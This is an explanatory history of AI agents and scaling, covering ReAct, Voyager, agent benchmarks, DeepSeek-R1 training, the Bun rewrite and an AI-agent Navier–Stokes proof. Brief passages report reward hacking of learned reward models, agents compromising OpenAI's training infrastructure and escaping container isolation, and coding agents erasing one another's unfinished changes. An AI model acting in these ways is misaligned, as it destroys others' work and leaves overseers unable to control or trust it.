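| I need to find who wrote the book, then where that person was born. | search[The Time Machine] | The article opens by describing a novel by H. G. Wells. |
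| The author is H. G. Wells. I need his birthplace. | search[H. G. Wells] | The first five sentences cover his books and his dates, but not his birthplace. |
| The opening doesn't say. I can look for "born" further down. | lookup[born] | A sentence says that Wells was born in Bromley, Kent. |
| That answers the question. | finish[Bromley] | |

Each row is one cycle. The model writes the thought and the action, and the scaffold adds the observation. A thought has no effect outside the context, but it helps because it is part of the model's input in the next cycle. In the third row, for example, the model writes that a search did not return enough information.

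Yao and colleagues tested this on two sets of factual questions and two simulated environments. ALFWorld is a text game about household chores, such as finding a piece of paper and examining it under a lamp. WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products, where the model must buy one that fits a description. The scores are percentages, and the ALFWorld scores are from the best of several prompts or training runs.

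| Test | Thoughts only | Actions only | ReAct | System trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need two or more articles) | 29.4 | 25.7 | 27.4 | 67.5 |
| Fever (checking claims) | 56.3 | 58.9 | 60.9 | 89.5 |
| ALFWorld | – | 45 | 71 | 37 |
| WebShop | – | 30.1 | 40.0 | 29.1 |

In the two environments, a model given one or two examples beat systems trained on 1,000 to 100,000. Human experts still did better in the shopping environment, with a 59.6% success rate, because they looked at more products and rephrased their searches more often. On factual questions the gain was small or absent, and on HotpotQA plain chain of thought did slightly better.

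ReAct changed the kind of mistakes the model made on HotpotQA. The team read samples of wrong answers and attributed 56% of the failures with chain of thought alone to invented facts, compared with none of the failures with ReAct. But ReAct introduced a new failure, in which the model got stuck repeating the same thought and action.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success in ALFWorld to examples that closely resembled the test problems, not to the mixing of thoughts with actions. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could hurt performance. ReAct's ALFWorld prompts did use examples of the same type of chore as the test, so the 71% success rate is weak evidence that the model could plan in an unfamiliar setting.

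### The autonomous programs of 2023

Until 2023 such systems were mostly research projects. That spring, an open-source program called AutoGPT let anyone with access to GPT-4 type in a goal and watch the model pursue it. The program split the goal into smaller and smaller tasks until it could do each one, and it could use the web. In *Fetch.ai*, Wooldridge, Bagoly and colleagues (2025) call it the first agent platform based on a language model, though several of them work for Fetch.ai, which makes such a platform. WebGPT and ReAct had already put a model in a loop with tools, so AutoGPT's novelty was more in who could use it and for what than in this design.

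The model was an ordinary GPT-4. The rest of the system was scaffold, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the "harness".

Stories of AutoGPT runs that went round in circles were common, but controlled tests give better evidence of the cause. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced an agent of the same name that plays the video game Minecraft, and compared it with the researchers' own version of AutoGPT. Both agents used GPT-4. Minecraft players make wooden tools first, then stone, iron and diamond ones. Each agent had three attempts. AutoGPT reached iron tools in all three but never diamond, while Voyager reached diamond once. AutoGPT needed an average of 92 rounds of prompting to make its first wooden tool, with wide variation between attempts, and Voyager needed an average of six.

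Voyager had three things that AutoGPT lacked. GPT-4 proposed each new task to suit what the agent already had and could do. Voyager stored every working program in a library for reuse. After each attempt, a second copy of GPT-4 checked whether the task was done and, if not, suggested changes.

In one case GPT-4 wrote a program to make an acacia axe, which doesn't exist in Minecraft. The program crashed, Voyager put the error message back into the prompt, and GPT-4 rewrote the program to make a wooden axe. If a task still wasn't done after four rounds, Voyager moved on and could come back to it later.

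When the team removed the checking step, Voyager found 73% fewer kinds of item. This drop reflects more than uncorrected mistakes, because the check also determined when the agent moved on. The whole comparison rests on a few runs in one game, with baselines that Voyager's makers had adapted, but it suggests that much of AutoGPT's trouble came from the program around GPT-4. The model also mattered, since Voyager found less than a fifth as many items when GPT-3.5 wrote the code.

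### Why small error rates ruin long tasks

Suppose a task takes 100 steps and an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and the agent never repairs one, its chance of finishing correctly is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If each step succeeds independently 95% of the time, the chance of completing a 100-step task is about 0.6%. At 99.9% per step, it is about 90%. A model that is 99% reliable per step would finish a five-step demonstration about 95% of the time, so it can look excellent there and still fail at most long tasks.

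If an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps but notices and fixes a share r of those errors before they do any harm, only 0.01 × (1 − r) of its steps end in a lasting error. With r at 0.9, that is one step in a thousand, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%, the same as if the agent had made a tenth as many errors and fixed none.

Real runs don't fit the formula exactly. Errors aren't independent, because a mistaken belief stays in the context and causes more errors later, and an agent stuck in a loop fails at every step after the first. Some errors do no harm. Repairs take extra steps, which can also fail. An agent also needs some sign that something has gone wrong. A crashed program gives an obvious sign, but a report with a false figure looks much like a correct one. The checker can be wrong too. Voyager's sometimes failed to recognise spider string in the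 inventory as proof that the agent had beaten a spider.

### Benchmarks for agents

Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, complained that a lack of benchmarks made it hard to tell how well programs like AutoGPT worked. They tested several models as AutoGPT-style agents on WebShop and ALFWorld, and found that suggestions from a smaller model trained on the task improved the results. Four benchmarks from 2023 and 2024 used tasks closer to ordinary computer work.

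In *WebArena* (2023), Zhou, Xu and colleagues built working copies of several kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a site for sharing code. In one task, the agent has to plan an efficient route around Pittsburgh's art museums and record it in a code repository. After each task, a program checks the agent's answer or the state of the site.

*GAIA* (2023), by Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, is simpler to grade because each question has one short, exact answer, though finding it is tedious. One question is how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial, according to a US government website. *OSWorld* (2024), by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, gives the agent a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard. The agent might have to update a spreadsheet of accounts from a folder of receipts, and a script then checks the file.

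*SWE-bench* (2023), by Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a project's code and a user's report of a problem, and has to write a change that fixes it. The grader then runs the project's own tests to check that the change passes the tests that the original human fix made pass, and that the tests that passed before still do.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best model at first | People | A later score |
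|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 2.0% | not measured | 81% (November 2025, on a checked subset of 500) |
| WebArena | 812 | 14.4% | 78.2% | 58% (January 2025) |
| GAIA | 466 | 15% | 92% | 67% (February 2025) |
| OSWorld | 369 | 12.2% | 72.4% | 66% (November 2025, on a revised version) |

The first scores are now history. OpenAI reported the later results for WebArena and GAIA, and Anthropic those for SWE-bench and OSWorld.

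SWE-bench's first score came from Anthropic's Claude 2, which wasn't acting as an agent. A search program picked out files that seemed relevant, and the model had to write the whole fix in one go, without running any code. In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang, Jimenez and colleagues put GPT-4 Turbo in a loop with commands for searching, editing and testing the code. It solved 12.5% of the tasks, while the same model without the loop had solved 1.3%.

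## Reasoning models and agents that work for hours or days, 2024 to 2026

Chain-of-thought prompts and ReAct loops got models to produce multi-step solutions without specific training to do so. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, on the AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest American high-school mathematicians. GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 questions and o1 solved 74%.

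OpenAI attributed the gain to reinforcement learning on the model's own chains of thought, but it did not publish the method and showed users only a summary of the chains. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, and *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave the first detailed public account of how a comparable model was trained.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

The team started from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion take part in processing any one token. They skipped the usual fine-tuning on human-written answers and went straight to reinforcement learning. The result was a first version called R1-Zero. Each round of training had four steps:

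1. The model wrote 16 answers to the same question. Its prompt told it to reason first and then give a final answer, but not how to reason.
2. A program checked each answer. For a maths question it compared the final result with a reference, and for a programming question it ran the code on test cases.
3. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0. (A separate reward went to answers in the required format.)
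4. Training adjusted the parameters to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The fourth step needs a number that says how strongly to push each answer up or down. DeepSeek's method compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

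Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong answer has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. If six of the eight were correct, each correct answer would have an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Training therefore reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rare. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, no answer differs from the mean and the group provides no training signal, so the method needs questions that the model solves only some of the time.

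Every step in an answer gets the same advantage, including wrong turns on the way to a correct result. Over many attempts, habits that appear more often in correct answers become more common. To keep the updates stable, the team capped how far a single update could favour an answer and used a penalty like InstructGPT's to discourage the model from drifting away from a reference copy. They replaced the reference copy every 400 steps.

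InstructGPT's training used a neural network to score answers. Guo and colleagues avoided this for reasoning questions because they had found that a model under heavy training learns to exploit such a network, which is known as reward hacking. A rule that checks a number against a reference is harder to exploit, but it restricts which problems the model can practise on. The team left mathematical proofs out of the training set because a program could not easily tell whether they were correct.

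Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, with 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. According to the revised version of the paper, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the team took the most common of several answers. The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no reward depended on length. The model went back over its work more often, and at one point its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. Accuracy jumped when the team doubled the maximum answer length late in training, so the old limit had probably been holding it back.

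The pretraining text included a lot of maths and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning added a new ability here or made an existing one more reliable.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese within one chain of thought. For R1 itself, the team first fine-tuned the pretrained model on a few thousand readable examples. This version scored only 59.0% on the AIME, which the team attributed to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning, with an added reward for staying in one language, raised the score to 74.0%. The team then did further fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples. Most of these were chains of thought from an earlier version of the model, kept only if they led to correct answers. After another round of reinforcement learning, the final model scored 79.8%.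 Worked examples in the prompt, which had helped GPT-3 so much, consistently made R1 worse, so its developers advise users to state the problem and the output format without examples.

### Spending compute on the answer

Before o1, developers who wanted better answers usually trained a larger model. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more computation used on each question. OpenAI's charts of both trends use a logarithmic scale for compute, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute again.

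Generating a token takes roughly two operations for each parameter in use, a third of what training on a token takes. With R1's 37 billion active parameters, a 300-token answer takes about 2.2 × 10¹³ operations and a 10,000-token chain of thought takes 7.4 × 10¹⁴, or 33 times as many. A larger model needs more computation for every answer, including the easy ones, whereas a reasoning model can use long chains only where they help. R1 does this to some extent, though it still sometimes writes far too much about a simple question.

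The other way to use more compute is to generate many answers and choose among them. On the AIME, o1 scored 74% with one answer per question, 83% with the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a trained scoring function ranked 1,000 answers. Choosing a right answer can be harder than generating one. Kaliaperumal gave 100 school-level maths problems to a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model solved 58 with a single answer and 62 by a vote among four, a difference too small to rule out chance. But at least one of the four answers was right on 79 problems, so a perfect method of choosing would have solved 21 more than the single answer did.

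The same gap appeared in a programming contest. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contestants' rules, with 50 submissions allowed per problem. It scored 213 points, around the middle of the human field. It would have scored 156 if it had submitted 50 of its candidate programs at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. It needed no selection method in that case because the contest's grader did the selecting.

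These gains were largest on tasks with clearly right or wrong answers. Human judges strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for maths, coding and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks. ARC Prize found that o1 scored only modestly on its benchmark of unfamiliar visual puzzles.

When o1 came out, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said that it thought for seconds but that the company wanted later versions to think for "hours, days, even weeks" (quoted in *o1*, 2024, a reference page on the model). A single chain of thought is a poor way to use that much time, because the model can't run a program or look up a fact partway through.

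### From long answers to long tasks

R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator. Guo and colleagues had also done little reinforcement learning on software, because a project's tests took so long to run that they slowed training. But they did have about 8,000 real bugs to train on, each with a description and a set of failing tests, and the same four steps apply to a bug.

Suppose eight copies of an agent each get a fresh copy of the faulty project. Each attempt is now a series of thoughts, commands and results instead of one long answer, and a program runs the tests at the end. If two copies have fixed the bug, each again gets an advantage of +1.73, which applies to everything the model wrote in that attempt, such as a decision to reproduce the bug before editing any code. An agent trained this way can learn when to use a tool, whereas ReAct relied on a few examples in the prompt to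 show the model when to use one.

The leading American companies publish little about how they do this, but it clearly requires many isolated computers, usually simulated ones called containers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a failure of this isolation. On 20 July 2026, the company temporarily shut down the container service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and restored the service with more restrictions.

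Longer tasks also need a larger context window. In October 2024, Anthropic described a simple coding agent with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In a typical case, it looked through the project, wrote a script that reproduced the bug, changed the code and ran the script again, finishing in 12 steps. Other tasks took more than 100 steps, and some attempts ended only when they filled the model's 200,000-token context window.

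The total number of tokens a model processes grows faster than the number of steps in a run, because the scaffold sends the model the whole history at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 100,000 tokens over 100 steps, or about 5 million. A run of 200 steps takes about 20 million. Storing the results of earlier computation reduces the computation needed for the repeated history, but it does not enlarge the context window. Developers therefore compress old context into summaries, or have the agent write notes to files that it can open later and that several agents can share.

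Besides saving time, running agents in parallel lets one agent check another's work. Each agent has its own context, so the reviewer's input doesn't include the mistaken assumptions of the agent it is checking. In the earlier formula, a separate reviewer can raise the share of errors that are fixed before they do harm.

By late 2025 vendors were reporting very long runs. InfoQ's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Tops SWE-Bench Verified, Extends Coding Focus beyond 30 Hours* (2025) covers one such announcement from Anthropic. Such figures measure elapsed time and don't show how often a person had to step in.

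OpenAI reported that in mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for each day of human work. But on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents did.

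### SWE-bench Verified, from 49% to 97%

The best-known measure of this change is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human reviewers confirmed were clear and solvable. Anthropic's two-tool agent scored 49% with an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, and Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% in July 2026. Kaliaperumal counts both scores as independent results, but Anthropic ran the first test itself. Princeton University's HAL team ran the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for its SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and got 38.0%.

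Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives a more consistent comparison because the testing company ran the four later models in the table below on the same minimal scaffold, with a single tool for running commands.

| Model | Released | Vendor's own score | Independent score | Independent tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | October 2024 | 49% | 38.0% | HAL team |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 74.9% | 69.0% | Vals AI |
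| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 81% | 76.4% | Vals AI |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 85.1% | 82.6% | Vals AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | – | 97.0% | Vals AI |

Vendors' scores were higher each time, although the gap shrank. Part of the difference comes from the scaffold, since a vendor can choose one that suits its model. A vendor's own scaffold doesn't always help, though. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% with Vals AI's minimal scaffold and only 76.4% with Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. The independent figures seem fairly repeatable. Willison reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% on the benchmark's own leaderboard, in a comparison that also used one simple scaffold for all models.

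The rise from 69.0% to 97.0% within a year is better evidence of model improvement than the longer rise from 49%, because the tester and the scaffold stayed the same. The gain was larger on bugs that take longer to fix. On those that would take a person less than 15 minutes, GPT-5 fixed 84% and Opus 5 fixed 98%. On the 42 tasks that would take between one and four hours, GPT-5 fixed 26% and Opus 5 fixed 90%.

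Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because it is saturated. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, another independent set of results, carries the label "Flawed". Even in 2026, most of the benchmark's tasks were small repairs, while several demonstrations that year involved far more work.

### Bun: half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so caused crashes and memory leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and the agents ran mostly on an early version of Claude Fable 5.

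Sumner and Claude began by discussing for about three hours how to express Bun's coding patterns in Rust. Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide. Other agents then went through the code and recorded in a second file how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. All the later agents took the same rules from these two files. Sumner tried the process on three files before starting it on all 1,448.

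Within about two minutes, the agents were running commands that hid or erased one another's unfinished changes. Sumner had Claude ban those commands and divide the work among four copies of the project, with 16 agents on each. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version and two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were prompted to assume the code was wrong.

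One fault they caught was the kind of memory bug that the move to Rust was meant to prevent. The new code compiled, but when it closed a connection, it released memory that another component was still using and would later release again.

At their peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute, and at first none of it worked. More loops of agents fixed the compiler errors, then got individual commands running, then worked through Bun's test suite, which makes about a million checks. Because the suite is written in TypeScript, it could test the Rust version exactly as it had tested the Zig one.

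Willison (2026) also provides outside evidence that the new code works, by showing that Anthropic was already shipping it to users. He examined the copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, on his own computer and found an unreleased version of Bun inside it, along with the names of 563 Rust source files.

Sumner estimated that a small team would have needed a full year, which may be optimistic. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years because people keep adding features to the old version.

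People still made the main decisions. Sumner chose to translate everything at once and keep the old design, and he spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and changing their instructions when something went wrong. The agents also started with a working program and its tests, a more complete description of what to build than most software projects have. The close translation left some of Rust's safety checks switched off in places, and Sumner planned to clean up these places gradually.

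### Navier–Stokes: a proof by 10,000 agents

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density they can be written as:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity and f is any outside force. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which would mean that the equations had stopped describing a real fluid. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize for a solution. Under the official rules, a solution must prove one of four statements. Two are that flows always stay smooth, and the other two are that some flow under a smooth force breaks down.

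On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, can break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest until a smooth force sets it moving. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a long, thin shape. Its centre shrinks and speeds up while the total energy stays finite. Near the breakdown, the other terms in the equation become enormous, and the difficulty was making them cancel so exactly that the remaining force stays smooth.

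The effort started on 1 September with a new internal model. Staff set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and gave the four versions of the Navier–Stokes question to separate groups. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Staff also assigned some easier problems, including one on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved a version of the Euler problem with no outside force.

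This persuaded the staff to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. They moved agents over from other problems, gave them the Euler solution and used Codex to pass useful ideas from group to group. They also switched to a better-trained version of the model partway through. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean accepted it, so the result is proved. DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1's training because it had no automatic way to check them. Translating a proof into Lean provides one, as long as someone confirms that the theorem stated in Lean matches the original question.

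The agents generated about 300 billion tokens on all the problems, as many as GPT-3 processed in training, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which would make the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million.

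Quanta Magazine describes the agents as autonomous but working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, and the company's own account is consistent with this. According to that account, people chose the problems, noticed which one had become promising and redirected the agents towards it, but did not supply the argument.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, alleges that OpenAI took up Navier–Stokes after hearing about his work with Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and the method behind it, Scientific American reports. The two had spent about a year on related problems. Scientific American traces their approach to two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had seen that an outside force might be the way to make solutions of the equations break down. On 15 August Buckmaster and Alpöge, working with language models, used this approach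 to prove that solutions of the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force.

OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort, and says it later realised that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It denies that its staff or agents saw any of their work before publication, points out that the proofs differ, and recognises their priority on the Euler problem with a force. But the two had been using OpenAI's products, and the company said it was unlikely, though it could not rule it out, that anonymised data from this use had helped to improve its models.

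Lean can't show where the ideas came from, because it only checks whether a proof is valid. A rumour alone could have helped by suggesting that such problems were now solvable. But OpenAI's agents also solved the Euler problem without a force, which Buckmaster and Alpöge had not done, so the pair's unpublished Euler proof can't be the whole explanation.

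## The view that growth in scale explains the change

On one view, GPT-3 and the agents that proved the Navier–Stokes result are products of the same growth in scale, although they look like very different kinds of system. Developers train models with more computation on more text, the models predict the next token better, and new abilities come with the better predictions. People found that a good predictor could work from examples in a prompt, and later that a better one could run in a loop with tools. "The few-shot era" and "the agent era" are, on this view, labels that observers applied to this growth afterwards.

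### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

The best-known general statement of this view, Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), predates GPT-3. It concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation are ultimately the most effective, "and by a large margin". Researchers usually plan as though the available computation were fixed, so they build their own knowledge of chess or speech into their programs. This helps for a while, but as computation gets cheaper, simpler methods that can use more of it, such as search or learning from data, overtake the hand-built ones.

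Sutton has doubts about language models as an example of this lesson. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they use enormous amounts of computation but also take in a great deal of human knowledge, because people wrote the text they are trained on.

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, takes GPT-3 as evidence that intelligence comes from "simple neural units & learning algorithms applied to diverse experiences" on a very large scale. It also suggests how predicting text could produce abilities that nobody designed. A network can lower its loss on sums by memorising common ones. As the training text grows, so does the list of sums, until a procedure for adding takes up less room in the network and predicts better. In-context learning could arise in the same way. Web pages contain many lists and other patterns, and a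 general method for inferring a pattern from its first few lines takes up less room than a separate rule for each.

GPT-3's arithmetic only partly fits this account. Its accuracy fell sharply as the numbers got longer, so it had probably learned something between a memorized list of answers and a general procedure.

Dario Amodei, who helped lead the GPT-3 work at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, set out a similar idea in a 2017 document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He argued that clever techniques matter little compared with a few basics, such as the amount of computation, the amount and quality of data, and a training goal that keeps working at larger scale. Amodei recalls hearing a short version of the idea from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who told him that the models "just want to learn". The practical advice was to remove obstacles such as bad data and unstable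 training, then make the training runs bigger.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's current chief scientist, holds much the same view. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he accepts that developers use various methods, but argues that these mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a better predictor.

### What the scaling laws predict

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put numbers on the curve. They trained transformers of many sizes at OpenAI and found that loss followed a simple formula in each of three quantities, provided the other two were not holding the model back:

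L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

Here N is the number of parameters (excluding those for the vocabulary and word positions), D is the number of training tokens, and C is compute in petaflop/s-days (one is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations). These are power laws, so multiplying N, D or C by a given factor always lowers the loss by the same percentage. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, and using ten times the compute cuts it by about 11%. Halving the loss through compute alone would take about a million times as much compute.

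Increasing compute lowers a model's loss by small but predictable amounts. The trend held over more than seven powers of ten, and details such as the network's depth and width made little difference. A laboratory could therefore use cheap models to estimate the loss of a very expensive one before paying for it. GPT-3's loss was close to the trend.

The 2020 paper also gave advice on how to spend a larger budget, and that advice turned out to be wrong. It recommended that a team with ten times the compute make its model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They fitted a formula with both quantities in it:

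L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited training text. DeepMind tested its conclusion by training a model called Chinchilla. The formula also allows a comparison between Chinchilla and GPT-3.

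| | GPT-3 | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.1 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Loss no model can avoid (E) | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Loss due to limited size | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| Loss due to limited text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| **Predicted total** | **2.00** | **1.94** |

Chinchilla has a lower predicted loss than GPT-3 with less than half the parameters. Having too little training text adds four times as much to GPT-3's predicted loss as having too few parameters. An infinitely large model trained on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would still have a predicted loss of 1.94, no better than Chinchilla's.

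Chinchilla also used nearly twice GPT-3's compute, but that explains the smaller part of the gap. A 50-billion-parameter model trained on 1.05 trillion tokens would take the same compute to train as GPT-3, and the formula gives it a loss of 1.96. These predictions apply to DeepMind's text and tokens, so they are not the losses OpenAI measured. DeepMind made a fairer comparison with its earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same compute as Chinchilla. On MMLU, Chinchilla scored nearly 68% and Gopher 60%.

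The constants were unreliable. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered the data from one of DeepMind's charts and could not reproduce the fit. Its refit gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these constants, the predicted losses are about 2.01 for GPT-3 and 1.97 for Chinchilla, which nearly halves the gap between them. The refit still implies that GPT-3 was trained on too little text for its size, and it agrees better than the original fit with DeepMind's rule of increasing model size and training text in equal proportion.

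### Three eras of training compute

If scale explains the change, compute is a natural way to divide the history. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems going back to the 1950s.

| Era | Starts | Compute doubles every | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning | 1952 | 20 months | 1.5 times |
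| Deep learning | about 2010 | 6 months | 4 times |
| Large-scale models | late 2015 | 10 months | 2.3 times |

The third era began when companies started training models with 10 to 100 times the compute that the existing trend implied. The estimate of its growth rate was the least certain because it was based on few systems. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI, which Sevilla directs, estimated that the training compute of notable models had grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010.

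Everything from BERT to the agents of 2026 falls within the third era. The trend in compute shows no break at GPT-3, ChatGPT or o1, as the scale view predicts. But a chart of compute can't show changes in how developers used it, so the lack of breaks is weak evidence that nothing else changed.

By late 2026 compute was also a poorer guide to which models were best. At a growth rate of four times a year, a frontier model six years after GPT-3 would have used about 4,000 times as much compute as GPT-3. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports a disclosure by Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling laws paper. He disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far less. That limit is only about 320 times GPT-3's compute, yet the disclosure covers models that set records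 for ability.

### How much came from better algorithms

A new method that reaches the same loss with half the compute has the same effect as doubling the compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) added a term for time to a scaling law and fitted it to models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. By their estimate, growth in compute still contributed more to the overall improvement than better methods did.

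In 2025 a dispute began over what such estimates mean. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed the period's main inventions from small models one at a time and found that these inventions accounted for a factor of less than 10. Other inventions described in the literature contributed a further factor of less than 10, which left at least 99% of the estimated gain unexplained.

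Gundlach and colleagues accounted for much of the gain in training efficiency by training models at several sizes. The advantage of transformers over the older recurrent networks grew with the compute budget. Suppose a new design makes training twice as efficient on a small budget, and this factor doubles each time the budget grows tenfold. After six tenfold increases, the factor is 128, even if the design itself hasn't changed. When they included this effect, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain, mostly from the switch to transformers.

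Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran a related experiment. They took a public training recipe and a public body of text from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. The largest used about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, better text was equivalent to a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and better models to a 3.7-fold increase. The combined gain was about 44-fold over six years, whereas halving the compute needed every eight months would give 512-fold. The two studies measured different things, but a smaller gain would be expected in small models if many gains appear only at scale.

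Patel and Han think work on model design mattered mainly because it made large training runs possible, by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Better text might also matter less to large models, which have spare capacity for low-quality material.

Supporters of the scale view can argue that the transformer improved models so much because compute kept growing, while their opponents can argue that the extra compute would have helped much less without the transformer. Both are right if the gains from compute and the transformer multiply each other, in which case neither accounts for a fixed percentage of the progress.

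### Is there enough text?

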